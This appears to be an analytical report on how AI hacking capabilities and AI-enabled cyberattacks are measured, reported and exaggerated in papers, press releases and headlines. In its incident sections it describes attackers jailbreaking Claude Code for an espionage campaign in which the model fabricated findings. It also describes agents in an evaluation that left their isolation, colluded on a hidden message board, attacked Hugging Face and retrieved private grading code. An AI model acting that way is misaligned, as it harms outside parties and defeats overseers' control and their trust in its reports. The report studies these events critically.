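Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggeration helped the 2011 releases get news coverage, though press officers might defend a bold release on the grounds that news editors ignore careful ones. For causal claims, 57% of exaggerated releases led to at least one story, compared with 50% of accurate ones. The gap was also seven points for the other two types of claim, and all three gaps could be due to chance. The confidence intervals range from a modest loss to a gain of more than 20 points, so the study found no clear gain but did not rule one out.

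Later evidence is mixed on whether exaggeration increases news coverage. In the 2019 replication, releases with exaggerated and accurate causal claims did equally well (57% against 56%), but journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage than accurate ones (34% against 53%). The Dutch team instead found that exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to make the news, though the interval of 1.02 to 2.04 only just excludes no effect. In an experiment described by Bratton and colleagues, trainee journalists judged releases that differed only in the strength of the claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither affected which stories they chose, and they mostly went by the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience.

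AI hacking has both, so a careful announcement about it would probably get plenty of attention. But none of these studies covered AI, and a company announcing a model also wants attention from customers and investors, which a count of news stories doesn't measure.

### When one page is both paper and press release

The Cardiff method for health research needs a separate paper to compare the press release with, and AI research often has none. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview put the results, charts, number of runs, limitations and advice to companies on a single page. If a lab overstated its findings in such a post and reporters copied it word for word, the Cardiff method would record no exaggeration.

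Comparing a document's claims with its own evidence can reveal exaggeration. *RIGOURATE* (2026) trains models to score how well the rest of a paper supports the claims in its abstract and introduction. A reader can do the same check by hand on AISI's post. Near the top, AISI wrote that the model could do tasks that would take professionals "days of work". It later estimated 20 hours for the simulated network attack, which is two and a half working days, so the claim holds. Its main conclusion covered small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already had network access, but its closing advice said that testing showed the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture", without mentioning size or access. The hacking puzzles partly support this slightly broader wording, but a reporter who quotes only the end of the post will pass on a broader claim than the main conclusion. The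 check can't find evidence that a lab left out.

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that sensational words in abstracts at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rose from 1.10 to 1.69 per 100 words between 2015 and 2024. A press release that matches its paper's tone today can therefore be more sensational than one that did so ten years ago.

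Test conditions can also drop out in a paper's own abstract, before any press officer sees it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluation papers turn a finding about a particular model into a claim about AI in general. It gives the hypothetical example of a medical study that tests a small, cheap model without tools or web search and ends up under the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The same mistake in a hacking study would make the threat look smaller. A company that read "AI can't write exploits" might be relying on a test of a weak model with no harness.

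### Coding the Mythos headlines

The seven-point scale adapts fairly easily to hacking claims. The examples below are invented.

| Level | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No claim about ability | "Institute publishes tests of Mythos" |
| 2 | Inability | "Mythos can't hack company networks" |
| 3 | Test result | "Mythos completes simulated network attack" |
| 4 | Ambiguous between test and world | "Mythos masters expert hacking" |
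| 5 | Conditional ability | "Mythos might be able to hack company networks" |
| 6 | Ability | "Mythos can hack company networks" |
| 7 | Unconditional | "Mythos hacks company networks" |

The Cardiff method needs two changes. First, coders must count claims that shrink as well as claims that grow. The Cardiff coders counted only the latter, but a level 2 headline about a test the model passed is also wrong. Second, coders must record whether a headline keeps the source's conditions, because it can keep the verb and drop them. For example, AISI's conclusion is already at level 6 because it called the model "at least capable" of attacking certain real systems, so a headline could leave out the limit on which systems without changing level.

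The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* shows why. Its headline is also at level 6, and it includes the most important condition, that the networks were weakly defended. It omits that they were small and that the model already had access, though the story's second sentence mentions that they were small. A subheading further down reads "Anthropic's Claude Mythos can autonomously hack corporate networks". The verb is just as strong, but the condition is missing, so a reader who skims the subheadings would take away a much larger claim.

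daily.dev, a site that collects technology articles, lists a story from The New Stack whose headline announced that the model had completed a full cyberattack simulation for the first time. This is at level 3 and is accurate. It leaves out the three-in-ten success rate and the lack of defenders, which seems fair in a headline when the word "simulation" is there to warn the reader.

BeInCrypto's headline, *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve Before*, is harder to defend because it suggests that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve any of these tasks. AISI had written that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025, a year earlier, and the body of the story gives that date correctly. The 73% is also slightly off. It was the model's average success rate over repeated attempts, so the model may have solved more than 73% of the tasks at least once.

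| Text | Level | Conditions kept | Compared with AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, headline | 6 | Weakly defended | Slightly inflated |
| The Decoder, subheading | 6 | None | Inflated |
| The New Stack, via daily.dev | 3 | Simulation | Accurate but incomplete |
| BeInCrypto, headline | 4 | Expert tasks, 73% | Inflated on novelty |

BeInCrypto got the baseline wrong, an error that the level and conditions columns don't capture, so a proper coding scheme would need a third column for comparisons with earlier systems. It would also need two independent coders and a random sample of stories. These four texts illustrate the scale but can't show how common each kind of headline was.

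Errors that make the threat look neither larger nor smaller need a separate category. For example, the Korean outlet Digital Today expanded TLO, short for The Last Ones, as "Terminal Level Operator".

### The lattice-cryptography papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in mathematical problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers expect these problems to resist quantum computers, which could one day break most of today's public-key encryption. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two of its new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices with a repeating algebraic structure that makes them faster to use.

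An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on these structured lattices. Its advantage is asymptotic, meaning it appears as the problem grows very large. If n is the size of each structured block, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises an exponential running time such as 2ⁿ from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps, but raises a quasi-polynomial one such as n^(log₂ n) only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The new algorithm's running time grows quasi-polynomially, but with much larger exponents than in this simplified example. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain security by adding blocks, and the attack's running time rises steeply with the number of blocks.

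For keys in actual use, the new attack is therefore far slower than the attacks cryptographers already knew, which were already too slow to be practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, saw the results before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest keys, a scale it calls "galactic". The other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, and Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

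Exaggerated claims spread before the research was public. Anthropic shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and rumours circulated for the next two weeks. On 28 November the website of the Pakistani newspaper The News International ran *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026), which opened by declaring that AI was "no longer a force for good". Elon Musk repeated a rumour that a lab had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. On the morning of 30 November Germany's cybersecurity agency said that its experts were reviewing that claim. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported this accurately in the text, but the headline said that the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked".

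Some outlets also exaggerated the lattice work itself. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) reproduces a link from 30 November in which the Guardian wrote that Anthropic was about to announce that it "has cracked encryption designed to protect against quantum computers". That claim is level 7 on the scale, but nobody could carry out the attack.

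Headlines became much more careful once the papers and the panel's statement were public. The Pakistani site that had asked about hidden breakthroughs now ran The News International's *Anthropic discovers potential weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers* (2026), with a line underneath saying that there was no immediate threat. Jungco's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (2026) conveyed the main condition with the word "theoretical". But Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) opened with "revelations" that the AI had "cracked" the two standards, and only later described Anthropic's findings as heavily qualified. It also quotes Toby Murray, a University of Melbourne professor, criticising Anthropic for letting speculation build for weeks. That seems fair, although cryptographers needed some time to check the results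 before publication. CIRG probably helped make the headlines more careful, because reporters could compare an independent text with the company's own on the same day.

Corrections could also go too far. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, was right that the attack endangered nothing in use, and the line below the headline said "no immediate threat". But the headline omitted "immediate", which made it stronger than the panel's view. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, and left open whether they would make the standards easier to break. Anthropic said the findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, came closer to the panel's view, with a headline that continued "not a reason to worry".

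CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level each system can support, and combine methods based on different mathematics. Delay would leave them relying on older encryption that a quantum computer could break far more easily. The panel also urged NIST to standardise more systems with diverse designs, and Otto notes that NIST has already picked a backup, HQC, that doesn't rely on lattices. On 3 December, Chowdhary (2026) summed up the position in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* as "No Panic, But Migrate Now", which matches the panel's advice. By then, US officials had a different reason for urgency.

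On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA alone signed a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". MacDonald (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*,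 which omits the qualification "some of".

Nobody can compare that headline with a paper, because the companies won't publish their methods and didn't name an algorithm in their statement. Two days later, according to Tangermann, the *New York Times* reported that the flaw affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps. The rumours about RSA and the lattice papers were still wrong, but the suspicion that labs were holding back a serious result about today's encryption was right. The "not a threat" verdict of 1 December covered only the four papers, and anyone who applied it to everything the labs had found was out of date by the next day.

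## Statistics and incident reports about AI in real attacks

Hacking tests measure what AI models can do under set conditions. Defenders and governments rely on attack statistics and reports of individual incidents to learn what attackers do with the models. Both are harder to check than test results, because attackers don't explain their methods and victims rarely publish their logs.

### How to make a figure for "AI attacks"

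Suppose a security firm investigates 200 ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. In 10 cases its staff find strong signs that AI wrote the malicious code. In another 50, the phishing email that tricked an employee reads as though a chatbot wrote it. In 80 more they find no trace of AI, but the gang responsible has reportedly used a chatbot for something in the past. The firm could announce that AI played a part in 5%, 30% or 70% of attacks, depending on which of these cases it counts. If it then left out 50 of the remaining 60 attacks because it couldn't tell who carried them out, the 70% would rise to 93%.

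The firm also has to decide whom to trust about whether AI was involved. Investigators who arrive after a break-in can rarely tell from the files and logs whether a person or a model wrote the code. An AI company can see what its users asked for, but often not what they did with the answer. It cannot see attackers who use a competitor's model or run one on their own computers.

Some figures measure how worried people are about AI attacks, not how many attacks occur. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The survey offered no evidence of such attacks.

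Labels can also change within a single study. An IBM-sponsored study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, covered breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM titled its global press release *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) and its British one *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026), while the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a 56% rise in "AI-driven attacks". A criminal who polishes an email with a chatbot has carried out an AI-enabled attack, but few people would call it AI-generated or AI-driven.

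The global headline also put the average cost at $6 million, the same amount the web page gives for attacks that extract information from an AI model. The match may be a coincidence, but those are attacks on AI systems, which are different from attacks that use AI.

IBM, CrowdStrike and many other publishers of such figures sell security products. That is a good reason to check a figure's definition and denominator before repeating it, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

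### The 80% ransomware paper

The best-known figure of this kind comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues. It reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, came from "AI-enabled" attackers. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, and the other two at Safe Security, which, according to Gooding, sells an AI-driven platform for measuring cyber risk.

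The paper's tables are enough to reproduce the figure of 2,272. It is the total number of attacks in 2024 by eight gangs that the team had labelled as AI users, whether or not a particular attack involved AI. If a gang had once used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all its attacks that year would count.

The denominator, 2,811, is the 2024 total for only ten gangs: the same eight, plus Play and Medusa, which had 539 attacks between them. The 80.83% is therefore the eight gangs' share of attacks by those ten, not of all ransomware attacks. If the ten gangs had carried out half of all ransomware attacks in 2024, the same labels would have given about 40% of all attacks. And because the table lists all ten as "AI associated", applying the team's own labels strictly would have given 100%.

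The labels themselves rest on the sources below.

| Gangs | Attacks counted | Source cited for the gang |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV, BlackBasta | 1,707 | Advisories from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Akira | 314 | A web page forecasting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | A security firm's account of one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | A security firm's page about one attack |
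| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point's research on AI-assisted ransomware |

Gooding reports that none of the CISA advisories mention AI, which removes the support for three-quarters of the count. The source for Akira was a prediction about the following year. The evidence is strongest for FunkSec. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* accepts that the group probably used generative AI to help develop its ransomware. Counting FunkSec alone would give 2.6%, which is no better as an estimate of the true share and only shows how much of the 80% came from the labels.

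The team also described ordinary features of malware as AI. They attributed the timing of LockBit's attacks, at night and on weekends, to AI models, although a timer could do the same. They also called the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, both from 2017, "AI-powered".

The wording became stronger at almost every step, starting inside the paper. In the body, Siegel and colleagues attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which describes the gangs rather than the role of AI in each attack. In the summary, they wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". *Newsletter #59* (2025) from Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research programme that published the paper, said researchers had been "able to determine" that AI now powered 80% of ransomware attacks. An MIT Sloan blog post then put the claim in its title, according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*.

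The trade press repeated the figure. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, called it "comprehensive, real-world data" and wrote that attackers were deploying AI agents that could run whole ransomware campaigns. The paper had described such agents as "emerging" in one place and as already in use in others. Sivesind also repeated an error from one of the paper's tables, which swaps the totals for ALPHV and BlackBasta. TechRadar inverted the figure in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* and told readers to expect the remaining 20% to shrink further.

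A Cardiff-style comparison of these stories with the paper would have found little exaggeration in the press, because the paper's title had already made the largest jump, from a claim about gangs to one about attacks.

### The withdrawal

The criticism came in late October 2025, more than six months after the paper. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and pointed out that it described Emotet, malicious software that had not existed for years, as driven by AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed at the title and then harder at the methodology.

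MIT took the paper down by 31 October. Church's blog post stayed up under a new title, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, with an editor's note that it no longer referred to the working paper. Siegel said that a new version was coming and that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". That aim is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with a newsletter announcing that the researchers had already measured it. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration.

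Corrections rarely reach everyone who saw the original. A copy of Sivesind's article from March 2026, five months after the withdrawal, has no correction, and people who read the article in September 2025 had no particular reason to reread it.

Some critics went further than their evidence. Beaumont wrote that he had never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other incident responders agreed. Their accounts are good evidence that software with built-in AI was rare in their cases at the time, but weaker evidence about AI use in general, since a responder usually can't tell whether a criminal asked a chatbot to write an email or fix a bug.

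The security firm Sophos (2026) later described a clear case, in which an attacker used about a dozen AI agents to write malicious software and test it against three security products, including Sophos's own. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection in days instead of weeks, and the attacker later used the results to deploy ransomware. Sophos added that the techniques weren't new. One case can't show how common such attacks are, but it does show that AI ransomware isn't purely a marketing invention.

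### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it described as the first AI-powered ransomware. Most ransomware carries finished code, but PromptLock carried written instructions that had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss:20b, generate the malicious scripts while the ransomware ran. The model could run locally, so PromptLock didn't need to contact OpenAI's servers, where the company might have noticed and blocked it.

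According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, ESET mistook a prototype by university security researchers for ransomware in criminal use. The researchers described the prototype in a paper under the name "Ransomware 3.0".

ESET correctly described what PromptLock did but was wrong about who had made it. Because PromptLock was a prototype, it is the same kind of evidence as the hacking tests. It shows that a small, freely available model can write working ransomware scripts when skilled people build the software around it, but not how many criminals do this. A statistic that counted PromptLock as an AI attack would be wrong, since there was no attacker or victim.

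Infosecurity Magazine repeated the error in late 2025 in an article meant to correct exaggeration, though its argument would have been stronger without PromptLock. The article listed PromptLock and FunkSec as two isolated examples of AI-powered ransomware and didn't mention the university.

### Anthropic's espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it considered the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the claims, state-sponsored attackers tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into ignoring its safety rules and used it to target about 30 organisations around the world. They got into a "small number" of them. Anthropic said Claude found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved through the networks and copied data out, while people did 10–20% of the work.

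That leaves 80–90% for the AI. The figure resembles the 80% in the ransomware paper, but it measures the AI's share of the work in one campaign, not how many campaigns use AI. It also treats all work as equal, so a person who spent ten minutes choosing the right target could count for less than a model that spent a day scanning the wrong one.

Anthropic cautioned that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Booz Allen found the same problem in its tests. In a real attack, somebody has to check the model's claims, so the time saved is smaller than one would infer from the 10–20% figure.

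Outside critics complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses or file fingerprints) that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Without them, nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the campaign. Critics also argued that most security systems would have caught the openly available hacking tools the attackers used.

The complaint about missing evidence still holds, because Anthropic's later account, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), relies on the same private data. It does answer the point about tools, though. The attackers used 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rates as medium risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* describes the tools as ordinary and the way they were organised as new. The attackers had connected standard security-testing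 tools to Claude Code, which then ran them, read the results and chose the next step by itself. If this account is accurate, the campaign was a new kind of operation, even though a defender could well have caught the individual tools.

Infosecurity Magazine gave two reasons why such attacks wouldn't soon become common. Attackers would have to check everything because AI fabricates results, and AI companies would ban the accounts they caught. Both obstacles are real, but neither has been very effective. Fabrication matters less to an attacker who has many targets and can easily try again, such as the hacker whose agents breached about 100 companies starting in September 2026. Bans don't stop anyone who runs an open-weight model, and those models are now only months behind the best closed ones.

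### Two framings of the Hugging Face break-in

An incident can also be hard to describe even when everyone agrees on what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

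The incident can be read as AI models outwitting the people in charge of them. The agents cooperated without permission and attacked a real company that was not part of the test. According to OpenAI, five of them also built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", implying that more capable models will follow.

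The other view is that OpenAI contained its agents badly. Agents that can share a message board and reach an outside company's systems aren't isolated, whatever the plan for the test was. California took this view when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

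Both descriptions can be true, since an escape needs a gap and something able to use it, but they lead to different conclusions about hacking ability. "Outwitted" implies that the barriers were strong, and the break-in doesn't support that unless someone shows how hard they were to get past. "Badly contained" can make the agents sound harmless, although they still broke into a working company's systems. Each description also serves the side using it, since a company facing a lawsuit would rather appear surprised than careless, and a state suing it needs to show that the harm was foreseeable.

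METR found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers. That is less sinister than a planned escape, but it is not reassuring, because an ordinary goal was enough to lead hundreds of agents into a real attack.

The break-in would count as an AI-driven attack under almost any definition, but it isn't evidence about criminals.

### What the 2026 data show

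Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is probably the broadest yearly study of real break-ins. The American telecoms company combined records from almost a hundred contributors, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between late 2024 and late 2025. In 31% of them, the attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, which made this the most common way in for the first time. (The chart behind the figure leaves out breaches that came from staff errors or misuse.)

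Verizon counted every exploited vulnerability, whether or not AI played any part. Slow repairs are one possible explanation for the rise that doesn't involve AI. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% a year earlier, and the typical organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix. AI may have contributed to the rise, but the 31% doesn't measure its contribution.

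Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), dated 19 May, connected the two anyway, stating that nearly a third of breaches started with exploited vulnerabilities "in an AI world". The phrase means very little, but headlines then tied the breaches themselves to AI. CGTN published *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026) the next day, based on a Reuters story. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* was that AI "helped hackers" in 31% of recent breaches. By 22 May, ThaiCERT, Thailand's official computer emergency response team, had repeated the claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

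The Cardiff team found the same pattern in health news, where most of the distortion began in press releases. Within three days, a government-linked website had turned a count of all exploited vulnerabilities into a count of AI attacks. Verizon also misreported a figure on its own site, changing a finding that attackers typically used AI for 15 techniques to "15% different attack techniques".

A separate part of Verizon's report has better evidence on AI, drawn from accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. The typical account holder sought Claude's help with 15 techniques. The typical technique already had 55 known malicious programs that did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted cases involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster and at larger scale.

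That conclusion seems right, but the method behind it is limited. Verizon and Anthropic classified behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and Guru and colleagues point out that it has no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack by itself. If what is new is how an agent combines familiar steps, counting the steps will not detect it.

Anthropic's longer study covers 832 banned accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised computer to others in the same network. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker was, how much the model helped and how much harm was done or possible.

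The two publications can leave very different impressions of nearly the same accounts. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a security practitioner's blog post (jcmunera, 2026), notes that Verizon's version covered 793 accounts and rated fewer than 1% of them high or critical risk. Anthropic stressed that the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Both can be true if many accounts moved from low to medium and very few rose higher.

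The rise from 33% to 56% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail about them, so they aren't a random sample even of the accounts it banned. Its detection improved during the year, which Guru and colleagues admit may explain part of the increase. A rising share of riskier accounts in a selected group also can't establish their claim that the number of attackers using AI was growing.

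The shorter announcement, from Anthropic (2026), goes further. Its first conclusion is that attackers "are using AI in the later, more complex stages" of their operations. The full study found that most attackers used AI in the early stages and much less once inside a network, and that this pattern stayed stable all year. Guru and colleagues called the shift towards later stages "subtle"; searches for user accounts inside a network, for instance, rose by 8.9%. The few attackers who used AI for lateral movement did have clearly higher risk scores, averaging 56.4 against 46.8 for all attackers. Part of that gap may come from how Anthropic built the score, which includes the model's contribution as well as the harm.

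None of these sources gives the share of attacks that use AI. Anthropic's data can't supply that figure, because the company knows how many accounts it banned but not how many attacks happened or how many attackers used something else. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm with its own records of break-ins, wrote in its *Incident Response Report* (2026) that attackers moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely in 2025, but that it worked as a "friction reducer" and not an "easy button". Verizon and Sophos reached similar conclusions. All three firms sell security services, so a more alarming conclusion would have suited them better.

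The biggest weakness of this evidence is now its age. The breaches Verizon studied happened before November 2025, and Anthropic's accounts end in March 2026, just before Mythos Preview. Verizon warned that AI's progress might already have made its assessment obsolete. The British NCSC's description of November 2026, with more and faster attacks but no new weaknesses, still resembles Verizon's. But the attackers in the Verizon report had none of the models that solved Zero Energy, which matters to anyone citing it in December 2026.

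## Why alarm over new cyber threats rises and falls

Alarm about cyber threats can rise and fall without much change in the evidence. Almost nobody in the security business can check a claim, buyers can't easily tell whether security works, sellers do better when buyers are worried, and most of the harm is out of sight. These conditions existed before AI, and they let weak figures about AI attacks, such as the one in the 80% ransomware paper, spread easily.

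### Who gains from alarm

A company that buys software to detect intruders and then notices no breaches for a year can't tell whether the software stopped attackers, missed them or had none to stop. Economists call a market where buyers can't judge quality a market for lemons, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows, though in security the seller often doesn't know either. Sellers in such a market compete on other things, and a frightening account of the threat is easy to produce.

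Victims also see less of the harm than they would after a burglary. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a company that discovers the theft may keep quiet. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) quotes an executive at the insurer Chubb who said in 2010 that the insurance industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data". Insurers surely know more now, but for years they had to guess when pricing the risk.

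The Mexican government breach reported in February 2026 shows how a security company can raise alarm with a claim its customers can't check. The startup Gambit announced that hackers using Claude and ChatGPT had stolen 150 gigabytes of data, and concluded that AI gives one person "the operational leverage of a nation-state". The theft was real, but Maschmeyer (2026) points out in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* that Gambit gave no technical detail, that the hackers had typed more than 1,000 prompts by hand, and that a month earlier a group working without AI had taken over 15 times as much data from the same government.

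Government agencies also benefit from alarm. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, thought that years of dire warnings seemed to have worked, and listed a White House cybersecurity coordinator and the military's Cyber Command among the results. Even honest officials will lean towards warning, because people whose job is to prevent attacks are blamed far more for one they miss than for ten false alarms. Some advocates also believe that fear persuades better than argument, although Renaud and Dupuis, in *Cyber security fear appeals*, found researchers divided on whether frightening people helps.

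Some people instead benefit from underreporting. Florêncio and Herley cite an earlier complaint that security vendors and police have a vested interest in "under- or over-reporting", and a breached company has reason to play down an attack to protect its share price.

A correct warning can also prevent the attacks that would have proved it right. Suppose every British company had patched its systems within hours after Zero Energy, as the NCSC asked, and few break-ins followed. That outcome would be equally consistent with a false alarm and a successful warning. Similarly, organisations spent years fixing the year 2000 computer bug, little broke, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary. Agencies can exploit this ambiguity by claiming any quiet year as a success, but it also makes them less credible when they were right.

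### Cyber-doom and the "cyber Pearl Harbor"

Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, studied what he and others call cyber-doom scenarios, hypothetical stories in which a cyberattack cripples power, banking or transport, causing the economy or society to collapse. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler wrote that terrorists could shut down the whole American banking system from Libya or Tehran. In 2010 Richard Clarke and Robert Knake described an attack that wrecks or disrupts all American infrastructure in fifteen minutes and kills thousands.

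People then judged real attacks by these stories. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared the 2007 cyberattacks on the country to a nuclear explosion. NATO set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn in response to the attacks, and one of the centre's scientists later described their immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

Lawson assumed, for the sake of argument, that hackers could take down infrastructure on a large scale, and asked whether collapse would follow. He compared the scenarios with the predictions of 1920s bombing theorists, who believed modern countries were so interconnected that a sudden air attack would paralyse them. Bombed societies turned out to be far more resilient than the theorists expected. His argument is strong against predictions of collapse, but it doesn't address whether such attacks are possible or how much damage they could do without causing collapse.

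The best-known scenario is the "cyber Pearl Harbor", a phrase that Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced through American debate from 1991 to 2016. They found that it nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage. Government officials drove the warnings and news media passed them on uncritically, often without evidence of who would carry out such an attack. Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, gave the most famous warning in 2012 when he described an attack that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life".

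Other cyber operations took place instead of the predicted "cyber Pearl Harbor." In 2015, the US government disclosed that Chinese hackers had taken records from its personnel office. In 2016, Russia interfered in the American presidential election, partly by stealing and leaking emails. In December 2020, news broke that Russian intelligence had entered many American agencies and companies through software from the firm SolarWinds. *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (Lawson and Valeriano, 2020) classed the personnel and SolarWinds breaches as espionage. People had called both breaches a cyber Pearl Harbor, though a real one would have been obvious without the label.

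So officials correctly expected serious attacks but misjudged what form they would take. Lawson and Middleton think this error did damage. Their C4ISRNET opinion piece, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), quotes the security analyst James Lewis, who said that focusing on infrastructure had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around". Their view is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what the government would have noticed in 2016 without the scenario. Even a better focus can lead officials to miss other threats. Lawson and Valeriano blamed the SolarWinds surprise partly on officials' worry about a hack of the 2020 election.

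Past failed predictions of cyber catastrophe are now used to argue that fears about AI are exaggerated. In *AI and Cyber*, published in 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Tom Johansmeyer argued that AI fears were following the path of the cyberwar fears that began in 1993, and that the real threat was hyperbole. Thirty years without a catastrophe is decent evidence that one is unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the threat from ordinary intrusions, which continued throughout that time. It is weaker still once something makes intrusions cheaper. The hacker who cheaply breached about 100 companies with AI agents did not cause a catastrophe, but the threat to those companies was real.

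In April 2026, Maschmeyer made a more careful version of the argument. He accepted that AI makes attackers more efficient and expected poorly defended targets to suffer for it. But he doubted that it makes skilled attackers more effective, arguing that attacks depend on deception and that language models are poor at both deception and original work. The evidence since then is mixed. Attackers did hit many poorly defended targets, and GPT-6 Astra scored no better than its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks. But the same model found zero-days in widely used software, the kind of original work he expected models to struggle with.

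### How one answer can make a billion dollars

Warnings usually come with an estimate of what cybercrime costs, and for a long time those estimates came mostly from surveys. Florêncio and Herley, both at Microsoft Research, showed how little can lie behind them. A survey of losses takes the average loss per respondent and multiplies it by the population:

estimate = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of reported losses

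With 1,000 respondents standing for 200 million people, each reported dollar becomes $200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

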